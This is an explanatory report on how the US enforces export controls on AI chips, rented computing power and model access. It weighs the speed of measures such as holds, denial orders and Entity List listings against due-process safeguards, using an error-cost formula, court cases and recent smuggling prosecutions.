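# Speed and Procedural Safeguards in Enforcing Export Controls on Chips, Compute and AI Models

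## What is being enforced, by whom, and why speed and procedure conflict

An export control is a law that requires companies and people to get government permission, usually a license, before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge to a foreign country or person. Governments apply them to weapons and to "dual-use" items, meaning civilian products with military uses. Advanced computer chips are now among the most contested dual-use items. The chips used to train commercial chatbots can also support weapons design or cyberattacks, and since 2022 the United States has restricted their sale to China.

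In the United States, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) gives the main powers over dual-use items to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS writes the detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), decides on license applications and investigates suspected breaches. The main concern with chips is diversion, meaning that controlled goods, or access to them, go to a user or use that the rules forbid. Officials who suspect diversion can act at once on thin evidence, or investigate first and risk losing the goods. They face that choice at every stage, from the first tip to a challenge in court.

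### What counts as an export

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* defines exports under the EAR to include any shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States "in any manner", so emailing a controlled chip design counts as an export. Goods that only pass through a country count as an export to their final destination. For example, a server sent to Malaysia for onward delivery to China is legally an export to China. The controls also apply to "reexports" from one foreign country to another and to transfers between users within one foreign country.

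Whether a shipment needs a license depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the use. Advanced AI chips need one if they are for a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo ("Country Group D:5"), which includes China. Officials can grant these licenses, and in January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The policy may soon tighten again. In December 2026, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to put three chip-control bills into the annual defense package.

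Rented computing power is harder to control because the customer never takes possession of a chip. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) quotes Congressman Josh Gottheimer complaining that adversaries dodge the controls by "simply renting what they can't buy". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, 2026, deals with much of this gap. The new control applies to the chips, not the rental contract. An exporter needs a license if it knows the chips are going to a data center, anywhere in the world, that provides a large volume of computing to companies from Macau or the embargoed countries.

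Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), counted across linked data centers. TPP, the measure of chip computing power in US rules, combines the number of operations a chip performs per second with the bit length of those operations, and it can be added up across chips. Nvidia's H100, a data-center chip from 2022, rates at roughly 15,800 TPP, so the threshold equals about 760 of them. If the data center doesn't provide enough information about its customers, the law presumes that the exporter knew, so an exporter cannot escape the rule by not asking. A data center may also need a license later if it takes on such customers after the chips arrive. Enforcement officials therefore have to find out who is using the chips as well as check that they are where they ought to be.

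Access to an AI model is the hardest item to fit within the law. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) points out that the model's weights (the numbers it acquired in training) stay in the United States while customers around the world use it through the cloud. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown. A January 2025 rule controlled some model weights, but BIS never enforced it and formally rescinded it in the November 2026 rule. In June 2026, before that rescission, the Commerce Department treated access to two models from the AI company Anthropic as an export. Mayer Brown calls this reading novel, and a customer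 promptly challenged it in court.

When a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States, the law treats the release as a "deemed export" to the country of that person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. Under this rule, a Chinese engineer on a work visa who reads controlled chip-design files in a California office has received an export to China. The rule does not cover object code, the compiled form in which software runs. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed exports* explains that it also does not cover people who have become US citizens or permanent residents. The June letter to Anthropic applied the same idea to the company's own foreign employees in the United States.

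### Who does what

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has a licensing side and an enforcement side. Its *Annual Report to Congress* says the licensing staff processed about 30,500 applications in calendar year 2025 and took 62 days on average. On the enforcement side, BIS's *Office of Export Enforcement (OEE)* describes special agents who carry firearms, make arrests, execute search warrants, serve subpoenas, and detain or seize goods about to be exported illegally. They can also order a company to bring goods back to the United States. Their leads come from export paperwork, industry and end-use checks, in which officials visit to confirm where exported goods are and who uses them.

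Customs officers watch the border. BIS agents train the outbound staff of US Customs and Border Protection to recognize and hold suspicious cargo.

The Justice Department handles criminal cases. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 766*, the part of the EAR on enforcement proceedings, states that BIS has no authority to bring or settle a prosecution, although its agents often do much of the investigating. According to The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026), Commerce made the early inquiries into Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that officials suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, and Justice then took the lead on the criminal side.

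Another body, the End-User Review Committee, decides which foreign parties go on the Entity List, a public list of parties to whom exports need a license that officials usually refuse. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, Commerce chairs the committee, whose other members are State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. The committee can add a party by majority vote but must vote unanimously to remove one.

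### From a warning letter to a prosecution

Officials who suspect a breach have seven main responses, here in rough order of gravity.

1. BIS sends a warning letter when it thinks that a violation may have occurred but that a fine is not justified, and the letter is not a final finding against the company.
2. Agents or customs officers detain goods that they suspect are about to leave the country illegally, and may go on to seize them.
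3. BIS sends a company an is-informed letter, a non-public notice that a transaction now needs a license, with immediate effect, because officials see an unacceptable risk in it and not because they have shown a past breach.
4. A senior BIS official signs a temporary denial order, which is public and bars a party from dealing in items under the EAR for up to 180 days, after hearing only the government's side ("ex parte") and on a showing that a violation is "imminent".
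5. The End-User Review Committee adds a foreign party to the Entity List on "articulable facts" that it has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests or poses a risk of doing so, a standard that the Bureau of Industry and Security adopted in 2008.
6. BIS imposes a civil penalty, either in a settlement or after an administrative case that it may open on "reason to believe" that a violation occurred.
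7. The Justice Department prosecutes, and must prove a willful violation beyond reasonable doubt to win a conviction.

The first five all come before proof, and so do the first steps of the last two, since a charging letter and an indictment are both accusations. For example, the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) reports that federal agents arrested the owner of a California technology company on October 1, 2026 over servers worth more than $300 million. At the time of the arrest, no court had found that the exports were illegal.

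A measure's legal severity is a poor guide to the practical harm it does. A large company can pay a fine and carry on, while a small one that loses its only source of chips may not survive a listing that required no finding of guilt. Not every restriction imposed before proof is provisional, meaning intended to last only until the facts are clearer. A temporary denial order has an expiry date, though BIS can renew it. An Entity List entry has none, and the June letter to Anthropic was to apply "until further notice", according to the text reproduced in The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*.

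The annual figures show how much of the work happens at the early end. In fiscal year 2025, which ran from October 2024 through September 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security counted the following:

| Action | Number |
|---|---|
| Warning letters | 455 |
| Detentions of goods | 705 |
| Seizures of goods | 232 |
| Completed administrative cases | 53 |
| Criminal convictions from BIS investigations | 65 |
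| End-use checks | 1,840 |

Warning letters, detentions and seizures together outnumber completed cases and convictions by about twelve to one, although one shipment can appear in several rows. There were 1,786 end-use checks after the goods had shipped and only 54 before BIS had decided on a license. The 53 administrative cases brought in $108 million, $95 million of it from a single settlement with the chip-design software company Cadence.

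BIS also reported 29 denial orders for the year, issued against parties whom a court had already convicted. The power to issue these orders is separate from the one for temporary denial orders, and it normally gives the party notice and a chance to comment first. In the same summary, BIS gave no count of temporary denial orders or is-informed letters, which are two of its fastest tools. The figures also cover every kind of item that BIS polices, and the list of convictions includes firearms for Mexico, aircraft parts for Venezuela and a machine tool for Russia. For chips alone, Commerce and Justice said in November 2026 that they had charged 17 defendants in six smuggling investigations.

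### The two errors and what they cost

An official deciding on incomplete evidence can make two kinds of error. A missed violation is a failure to act in time against a real violation. A wrongful action restricts or punishes a party that did not violate the rules and was not about to. The government can make this second error without breaking the law. Because a risk is enough for a listing, the committee can follow all its rules and still list an innocent company. More investigation reduces both errors, but it takes time, and in this field delay helps the violator.

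Chips are small for their value and easy to move. In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion worth of Super Micro servers to China through front companies in Southeast Asia. BIS can order the return of such goods, but a buyer in China has little reason to obey. Rented computing power leaves even less to recover, because a developer can train a model on a cluster in weeks or months and keep it after the access ends. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* describes a letter in which Senator Maria Cantwell cited reports that the Chinese companies Alibaba and ByteDance had trained models on Nvidia chips in overseas data centers. With a finished model, there is hardly any time between access and harm. Someone who wants to use it to find and exploit a software flaw may do so within the same session.

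Acting quickly also causes harm, often to people whom nobody suspects of anything. In June 2026, Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it cut off everyone. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned of interruptions at businesses that had built the models into their own systems. The government lifted the restrictions on June 30, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026), but users had already lost 18 days of service. A company under suspicion can lose customers and suppliers just as quickly, and may not regain them even if officials later clear it. Foreign governments can retaliate with controls of their own. Haste can also weaken enforcement, because BIS depends on companies to report suspicious orders and disclose their own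 mistakes, and a company that expects to be cut off before it is heard has less reason to come forward.

Due process, the legal requirement of fair procedure, is the usual protection against wrongful action. Its core requirements are notice, reasons, and a chance to answer before an impartial decision-maker. Notice conflicts most directly with speed, because a smuggler who learns that officials are about to block a shipment can send it early or by another route. A hearing adds further delay. A company has 30 days just to answer a BIS charging letter, and a shipment of servers can cross several borders in that time.

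Procedure does not explain every delay, however. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reported that Commerce opened its inquiry into Megaspeed in 2024 but did not add the company to the Entity List until November 23, 2026. The committee's rules call for a vote within 30 days of a proposal, unless all members agree to postpone it, and do not require a hearing for the company first.

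## How sure officials should be before acting

How sure officials need to be that a violation is real depends on how much harm each kind of error would do. A weak suspicion is enough if a missed violation would do great harm and a wrongful action would do little, but officials need strong evidence if the reverse is true.

### The basic rule

Let p be the probability that the violation is real, L the harm it will do if nobody stops it, and C the harm that a measure does to a party that turns out to be innocent. Officials who do nothing face an expected loss of pL, the harm of the violation multiplied by its probability. Officials who act face an expected loss of (1 − p)C. They should act when doing nothing has the larger expected loss:

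pL > (1 − p)C

Solving for p gives the threshold, written p*:

p* = C / (C + L)

Officials should act when the probability of a violation is above a threshold that depends on how the harm of missing a real violation compares with the harm of acting when there is none. If the two harms are equal, the threshold is 50%. If missing a real violation is nine times as harmful, the threshold is 10%.

In an example with invented numbers, BIS receives a tip that a distributor's next shipment of servers will end up in China, and officials estimate that the diversion would do $180 million of harm. Barring the distributor from all trade in controlled goods for 180 days would cost an innocent firm $20 million, so the threshold for that order is 20 / (20 + 180), or 10%. Holding only the one shipment for 14 days would cost an innocent firm $2 million, so the threshold for the hold is 2 / (2 + 180), or about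 1.1%.

Suppose the tip makes officials 5% sure. Doing nothing has an expected loss of $9 million (5% of $180 million). The long order has an expected loss of $19 million (95% of $20 million), so it would do more harm than good. The hold has an expected loss of $1.9 million, so officials should impose it.

This comparison overstates the benefit of the hold, because the servers can leave on day 15. L should count only the harm that a measure prevents, and a hold prevents the full $180 million only if officials learn enough in two weeks to follow it with a longer measure. Likewise, if the buyer could replace half of the servers through another supplier, the order would prevent only $90 million of harm, and its threshold would rise to about 18%.

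### What two weeks of investigation is worth

The value of the hold therefore depends on what investigators can learn during it. In 1,000 cases like this one, again with invented numbers, a 5% chance of smuggling would mean that 50 distributors are smuggling and 950 are innocent. After two weeks, investigators have evidence against 45 of the smugglers and, by mistake, against 55 of the innocent firms.

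For those 100 firms, p has risen from 5% to 45%. More than half of them are false alarms, but p is well above the 10% needed for a long order, so officials should issue one against each firm. For the other 900, p has fallen to about 0.6%, which is too low even for another hold, so officials should release them. The table gives the average loss per case, not counting the officials' own time.

| What officials do | Harm from missed violations | Harm to innocent firms | Total |
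|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $9.0 million | $0 | $9.0 million |
| Issue the 180-day order at once | $0 | $19.0 million | $19.0 million |
| Investigate without a hold, while half of the smugglers ship their goods | $5.0 million | $1.1 million | $6.1 million |
| Hold for 14 days, investigate, then decide | $0.9 million | $3.0 million | $3.9 million |

Holding the goods while investigating is the best option here. But if fewer than about 23% of the smugglers could ship within two weeks, officials would do better to investigate without holding the goods, because the hold would cost innocent firms more than it saved.

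Investigation is also worthless when no likely finding would change the decision. If officials start out 60% sure, and the evidence most favorable to the suspect would only bring them down to 20%, the long order passes the test either way, and waiting only gives a smuggler more time.

### Where the rule comes from

Judges face the same problem when a party asks for a preliminary injunction, a court order that binds the other side before trial. In *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, the federal appeals judge Richard Posner (1986) stated the rule in nearly the form used here. A small maker of surgical staplers had tried to drop its distributor, and a trial judge had ordered it to honor the contract until the trial. Posner reasoned that a judge who must act quickly on an incomplete record should "minimize the costs of being mistaken". The judge should grant the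 injunction if the plaintiff's chance of winning times the harm of a wrongful denial exceeds the defendant's chance of winning times the harm of a wrongful grant.

Posner counted only irreparable harm, which a later payment would not make up for, and he included harm to third parties. The distributor had posted a $5 million bond, from which the stapler maker could recover losses if the injunction proved mistaken. BIS posts no bond when it issues an order, so more of an innocent firm's loss belongs in C.

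Posner called the formula new but the analysis standard, and cited a 1978 article by the law professor John Leubsdorf. Leubsdorf had argued that judges should aim to minimize the irreparable loss of legal rights that hasty decisions cause, and Bray (2026) lists the article among the main works on the subject. Some judges objected to the formula. One member of Posner's own panel dissented, accusing the majority of a wholesale revision of the law. In the Seventh Circuit's *Ball Memorial Hospital, Inc. v. Mutual Hospital Insurance*, Judge Will called the formula "intellectually diverting" and pointed out that the court had since reaffirmed the traditional tests. Posner himself had said that judges usually cannot put numbers on the factors, so the formula is best used here to show which facts matter and in which direction.

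Economists call this reasoning error-cost analysis, and they have applied it to trials as well as injunctions. Civil courts normally find for the party whose case is more likely than not to be true. Kaplow (2012) notes in *Burden of Proof* that John Kaplan in 1968 and Posner in 1973 both observed that this 50% standard makes sense only if the two possible errors are equally harmful. Kaplow adds that they rarely are when the decision is whether to stop future conduct. An examiner, for example, should be much surer of a driver who will carry hazardous substances than of one who wants an ordinary license. Doctors similarly give a cheap, safe treatment on a slim chance that it will help, but give a dangerous one only when they are almost certain of the diagnosis.

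Punishing past conduct is a different problem, because a penalty cannot undo the violation and works mainly by changing what other people expect. Kaplow illustrates this with a town where police ticket parked cars at random and a court upholds half of the tickets by flipping a coin. Paying the meter does not change a driver's chance of a fine, so nobody pays. Every driver the court fines is therefore guilty, but the fines deter no one.

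The threshold formula therefore suits holds and temporary orders better than fines. Some measures both prevent harm directly and deter others. Kaplow's example is taking away a drunk driver's license, which keeps that driver off the road and discourages other people from driving drunk. Adding a company to the Entity List also has both effects, so officials have to weigh deterrence as well as the shipments they would stop.

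### Mathews v. Eldridge

The Supreme Court used similar reasoning to decide how much procedure the US Constitution requires. In 1972, officials concluded that a man named Eldridge had recovered from his disability, and they stopped his Social Security payments. They had given him their reasons and let him reply in writing, but he argued that he was entitled to a full hearing before the payments stopped. Justice Powell (1976), in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, wrote for the majority that courts should generally weigh three factors:

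- the private interest that the government's action affects
- the risk that the existing procedure will take that interest away by mistake, and how much an additional safeguard would reduce the risk
- the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of the safeguard

These correspond roughly to the terms of the formula. The private interest is part of C, the risk of a mistake depends on 1 − p, and the government's interest includes L. But the Court was asking whether one more safeguard would be worth the burden it adds, which is closer to the calculation about two weeks of investigation than to calculating the threshold.

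Eldridge lost because the Court thought that written reports from doctors were fairly reliable evidence, so a hearing would prevent few mistakes. It also noted that he would receive back pay if he won later. Six years earlier, in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, the Court had required a hearing before welfare benefits were cut off, because recipients might have nothing to live on while they waited.

An exporter has a stronger case for more procedure than Eldridge did in two ways. It won't be compensated for customers it loses, as Eldridge would have been for lost benefits if he had won. And a smuggling case may depend on an informant's honesty or a buyer's intentions, which are harder to judge on paper than an X-ray. But an exporter can move the goods while it waits for a hearing, which gives the government a much stronger reason to act first than it had against Eldridge.

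### Objections to the formula

L and C have to be estimated, often by the same officials who want to act, and small changes in the estimates can reverse the answer. If the 180-day order would cost an innocent distributor $60 million because its customers would never come back, the threshold rises from 10% to 25%.

The judges in *Mathews v. Eldridge* also had trouble estimating the harm from wrongly stopping disability benefits. The majority reasoned that disabled workers often have other income. Justice Brennan, dissenting, called this speculation and noted that Eldridge had lost his home to foreclosure and his furniture to repossession, leaving the whole family to sleep in one bed. The parties also disagreed about how often the agency was wrong. Depending on the method, the share of decisions that officials later reversed ranged from 3.3% to 58.6%.

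Bias makes the problem worse. Kaplow points out that promotion, publicity and the fear of embarrassment can influence which cases enforcers pursue. He thinks a very high threshold may be best where a government might use the law against its political opponents, but concedes that nobody can reliably identify those cases in advance. Cogdill (2024), in *The Law of Vibes*, argues that the standard for preliminary injunctions should limit the effect of judges' biases. The same reasoning supports having someone outside an export control investigation check the estimates.

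An official who signs an order is already guessing at both harms, even if the order gives no numbers, and writing the estimates down gives a reviewer something to dispute. Some decisions also stay the same when the estimates are far off. If the diversion would do only $60 million of harm, a third of the original estimate, the threshold for the 14-day hold is still only 3.2%, so a 5% suspicion is enough to justify it.

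A catastrophic L creates a more serious difficulty. Suppose officials believe that a shipment could contribute to a disaster costing $1 trillion. For an order that would cost an innocent firm $20 million, the threshold falls to about 0.002%, or one chance in 50,000. Almost any rumor would meet it, and officials who acted on every suspicion of that strength could issue orders against about 50,000 innocent firms for each violator they stopped.

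A shipment of a few hundred chips adds only a little to what a buyer may already have, so officials should count in L the harm from that addition, not the whole disaster. C also grows as officials act more often, because cutting off thousands of innocent firms would disrupt supply chains and provoke foreign governments, in addition to harming each firm.

These replies are weaker when a single act could do most of the harm. If someone steals an advanced model's weights, for example, nobody can recall the copies. Even then, a huge L is a reason to act early but not to refuse a review afterwards, because hearing from the company adds little risk once the goods or the access are on hold.

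Wrongful actions also discourage lawful activity by firms that were not the target, an effect Kaplow calls "chilling." Doctors who fear lawsuits avoid high-risk patients, for example, and companies that fear antitrust cases compete less aggressively. An exporter that sees a competitor cut off by mistake may stop selling to a whole region, including its lawful customers. If each wrongful 180-day order led other firms to give up lawful trade worth $30 million, C in the example would rise to $50 million and the threshold to about 22%. The same order may also deter real smugglers, which would lower the threshold. Kaplow offers a general theory and does not measure either effect for export controls, so the net adjustment is uncertain.

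He also shows that the number of mistakes can be a misleading measure of how well a system works. A stricter standard of proof encourages more lawful activity, so officials have more innocent parties to suspect, and wrongful findings can increase even as the system improves.

The last objection is that fairness is not a matter of adding up harms. If officials cut off a company by mistake, it can reasonably complain that nobody listened to it, even if the policy reduced total harm. No estimate of L answers that complaint. Powell's opinion in *Mathews v. Eldridge* quotes an earlier justice on the right to be heard before suffering "grievous loss of any kind". But the Court said that some form of hearing must come before a final loss of property, and used the three factors only to decide how elaborate the procedure should be and how much of it must come before the government acts. On this view,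 officials can use the formula to choose a temporary measure, but a low threshold does not entitle them to make it permanent without hearing the company.

### How much procedure is too much

Safeguards take time and staff, and a government can have too many of them. In *The Procedure Fetish*, the law professor Nicholas Bagley (2019) argues this about American administrative law, the rules on how agencies may act. He says lawyers defend almost any procedure by claiming that agencies would lose legitimacy without it, which nobody can test. In his view, public trust depends more on whether an agency is capable, prompt and fair than on the procedures it follows. The Federal Reserve sets interest rates without the usual public comment process, and 63% of Americans viewed it favorably. Procedure can also favor large companies, which can afford to overwhelm an agency with technical comments and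 threaten to sue.

Bagley points out that courts review what agencies do far more readily than what they fail to do. A company that BIS wrongly restricts can at least try to challenge the decision, but hardly anyone can sue over an illegal shipment that BIS let through. An agency that mainly wants to stay out of court therefore has a reason to hesitate to act. "Abundance" liberals such as Ezra Klein and Jen Pahlka have embraced the argument of Bagley's article, according to an essay from the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank.

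Defenders of procedure worry more about arbitrary power. Bressman, in *Beyond Accountability* (2003), argues that making agencies answer to elected politicians is not enough, because arbitrary decisions also threaten the agencies' legitimacy. Walker (2017) responds to an earlier article by Bagley that criticized courts for routinely striking down defective agency decisions. Walker defends the ordinary practice of sending such decisions back to the agency, arguing that it discourages arbitrary use of the agency's powers and lets courts influence how the agency works more generally. If he is right, a company that wins its case may also improve how the agency treats other companies later.

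Much of Bagley's evidence concerns how agencies make general rules, on which thousands of parties can comment. An enforcement action targets a named party, which may know facts that officials do not. Bagley accepts that formal procedure can add legitimacy when an individual's rights are at stake, but he is skeptical that it does when the audience is corporate America. Export enforcement falls between these cases because its targets include both large corporations and small firms that hold an owner's entire savings.

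Considering when each step happens narrows the disagreement between the two camps. Bagley's criticism is most persuasive against steps that delay urgent action and seldom change the result. Bressman and Walker's case for reasons and review still holds if both come after officials have stopped the goods. A step required before officials act should change enough decisions to justify the delay, as the two weeks of investigation did in the example.

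### Matching the evidence to the measure

C differs so much between measures that no single standard of proof can suit them all. Officials should need more evidence the longer and broader a measure is and the harder it is to undo. The figures below are again invented, with L still at $180 million.

| Measure | Harm to an innocent party | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day hold on one shipment | $2 million | 1.1% |
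| 180-day order against one firm | $20 million | 10% |
| 180-day order that also covers the firm's affiliates | $60 million | 25% |
| Restriction with no end date that closes the firm | $180 million | 50% |

This table gives percentages, but US export law describes the required certainty in words. For example, a violation must be "imminent" before BIS issues a temporary denial order. The order of the percentages in the table matters more than their exact values.

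Extending an order to a company's affiliates harms more innocent people, but it may also stop a smuggler from moving the business to a sister company. Officials should broaden an order only as far as the extra protection justifies the extra harm.

Officials should give particular weight to irreversible harm because later evidence cannot undo it. A firm loses ten days of business if officials lift a hold after ten days, but clearing a firm that has already closed comes too late. Posner made a similar point about the stapler maker, which filed for bankruptcy two months after the injunction. He argued that a judge should count the risk of insolvency as a cost of the order. Smuggling can be just as irreversible, so officials should favor measures that stop the goods quickly and can be lifted without lasting damage.

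Officials should also reassess the evidence as time passes. Posner noted that the balance of harms might change if the injunction lasted for years, and the same is true of a trade restriction that officials keep renewing. If investigators search for six months and find nothing, they should also lower their estimate of the probability of a violation, because smuggling would probably have left some trace. An order that passed the 10% test when officials were 15% sure should lapse if the search lowers their estimate to 8%.

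## Finding and testing signs of a violation

The threshold formula is only as reliable as the estimate of p, the probability that a violation is real. Officials usually start with one suspicious sign, such as an odd shipping record, and then look for evidence that would confirm a violation or explain the sign some other way. Their sources differ in how quickly they provide evidence, what that evidence proves and which innocent explanations it can't rule out.

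### Records, suppliers, tips and intelligence

Shipping records can raise suspicion early, because US exporters normally file the details of a shipment before it leaves. But the records show only what the exporter declared, which may differ from where the goods ended up. In a case against a California company called ALX Solutions, investigators found at least 20 shipments to shipping and freight companies, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Chinese Nationals Used US Firm to Illegally Export Chip Tech to China* (2025). Freight companies also handle lawful cargo, so such an address justifies further inquiry but little else. Despite these records, the illegal exports ran from October 2022 to July 2025, according to prosecutors.

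Smugglers can also lie on the forms. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* describes Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman who pleaded guilty in October 2025. He and others had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, using paperwork that misstated both the goods and the recipients. An automated search of declarations for AI chips will miss chips declared as something else. Bank records can expose a scheme hidden by false shipping papers, since Hsu and his company received more than $50 million in wire transfers from China. Such transfers don't prove a violation on their own, because Chinese customers also pay American companies for many goods that need no license.

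Sales records can reveal a customer growing suspiciously fast, but many honest customers in the AI industry also grow fast. National trade figures have the same problem. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of AI chips after the United States tightened its controls on China. Smuggling probably explains some of this, but data centers there were also renting computing power to Chinese companies, which many in the industry believed was legal.

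A supplier can refuse an order before any chips ship, without proving a violation. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes an alleged attempt in October 2023 to buy 750 servers for $170 million through a false customer in Thailand. One company's compliance controls stopped the purchase, and a second order for 500 servers also failed. The U.S. Department of Justice announced charges against three people in *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*. They were arrested or surrendered in March 2026, more than two years after the first order. However, a refusal shows only that the customer's answers did not satisfy the supplier. A genuine start-up, like a false customer, may have a thin website and no financial history.

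Suppliers earn money from the sales they are supposed to question. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, argues in *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026) that self-policing has clearly failed and calls for stronger laws on checking customers. The Thai orders are a counterexample, but the cases that reach court are not enough to calculate how often self-policing works.

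Tips can arrive before a shipment or years after it. An insider may know about a plan that appears in no official record. In the Thai case, prosecutors allege that one defendant told another to remove every mention of China from a pitch to outside partners, and the other replied that they had already shared the details. Anyone who received those details could have called BIS. But a tipster may be a competitor hoping to damage a rival, or an employee who does not know the company has a license, so officials need to check a tip against evidence the tipster does not control.

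Intelligence agencies may learn of a plan before anything ships, but they can be slow to share it for fear of exposing a source. Officials may then be unable to show the company the evidence, so the company cannot correct any errors in it. Intelligence may also concern a person rather than the goods. According to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026), US intelligence reportedly identified a woman as a Chinese spy, which Beijing denies. Eastland reports that her Singapore company was under investigation for export violations. Even if she is a spy, that does not show where any chip went.

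### End-use checks and the Supermicro case

An end-use check gives officials better evidence than documents do, because they can inspect the goods and compare serial numbers. It is also slow, because officials have to travel and need the foreign government's cooperation. Nearly all of BIS's checks in fiscal year 2025 took place after shipment, when a diverted server might already have been in China.

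A successful check shows that the goods were there on the day of the visit. A failed check may have an innocent explanation, such as a server sent away for repair. Sometimes the foreign government blocks the visit. Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls Targeting China's Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Industries* describes an October 2022 policy under which BIS then automatically considers the company for the Entity List or the Unverified List, which names foreign parties that BIS has been unable to vouch for. The policy pressures governments to admit inspectors, but it can hurt a company that had no part in the refusal.

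The Supermicro case suggests how badly inspections can fail. In March 2026, prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the American server maker, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, who worked in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the men used a Southeast Asian company as the supposed customer for servers meant for buyers in China. Prosecutors allege that this company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025.

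The table follows the indictment, with details from Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers*.

| When | What prosecutors allege |
|---|---|
| Late 2024 | Supermicro's compliance team starts an audit of the customer, and Chang arranges for a "friendly" auditor |
| Late April to mid-May 2025 | Servers worth at least $510 million go to China |
| August 2025 | Supermicro audits the customer again, and the conspirators show replicas in place of the missing servers |
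| December 2025 | A BIS officer inspects the servers, and the conspirators use replicas again |

If the allegations are true, half a billion dollars' worth of servers disappeared in about three weeks, and BIS did not look for them until seven months later. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), Supermicro's compliance team acted sooner, putting shipments on hold and beginning audits as the customer's orders grew, but Liaw and Chang took steps to get the holds removed. Compliance holds offer little protection when people who benefit from the sale can lift them.

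Some of the evidence could also have an innocent explanation. In January 2025, when new export restrictions were due to begin on May 13, Liaw allegedly texted the customer, "We need to speed these up before May 13!" Companies often hurry to ship before a rule changes, which is legal if the shipment doesn't need a license yet. So the message is incriminating only alongside evidence that the servers were going to China.

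Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice (The Indian Express, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). A judge will sentence him in September 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Chang has not appeared in court. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and the court moved his trial to March 2027 after his lawyer said a grand jury subpoena to the company might produce documents useful to the defense (Rubenfeld, 2026, *Supermicro co-founder’s US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*). Sun's plea makes the general account more credible, but it does not prove the charges against the other two.

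Supermicro is not a defendant, and it says its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme. Fortune (2026) reported that, after an internal investigation, the company dismissed some employees in sales, technical support and business development for breaking company rules. Its shares fell 33% in one day after the indictment, so its investors lost heavily although nobody had accused them or the company of a crime.

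### Checking where a chip is

Checking a chip's location remotely could replace many of these visits. In one method, a server at a known location sends the chip a coded challenge and measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the signal has traveled at most 3,000 kilometers there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometers of Singapore and cannot be in mainland China. The check takes almost no time and can be repeated every day.

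A slow reply proves much less than a fast one, because a congested network can delay an answer from a chip that is where it should be. A missing reply is also ambiguous, because the owner may have smuggled the chip, put it in storage or disconnected it from the internet for security. The method also works only if nobody has copied the secret key inside the chip.

The Chip Security Act, a bill first introduced in May 2025, would require chipmakers to track advanced chips and tell the government if they suspected diversion, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the draft allowed three methods: inspections of facilities, written assurances from companies and location signals from the chips. Written assurances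 would add little, since a smuggler who forges shipping papers can also sign a false assurance. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, concluded in September 2026 that location signals were the cheapest of the three.

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when journalists asked about his account.

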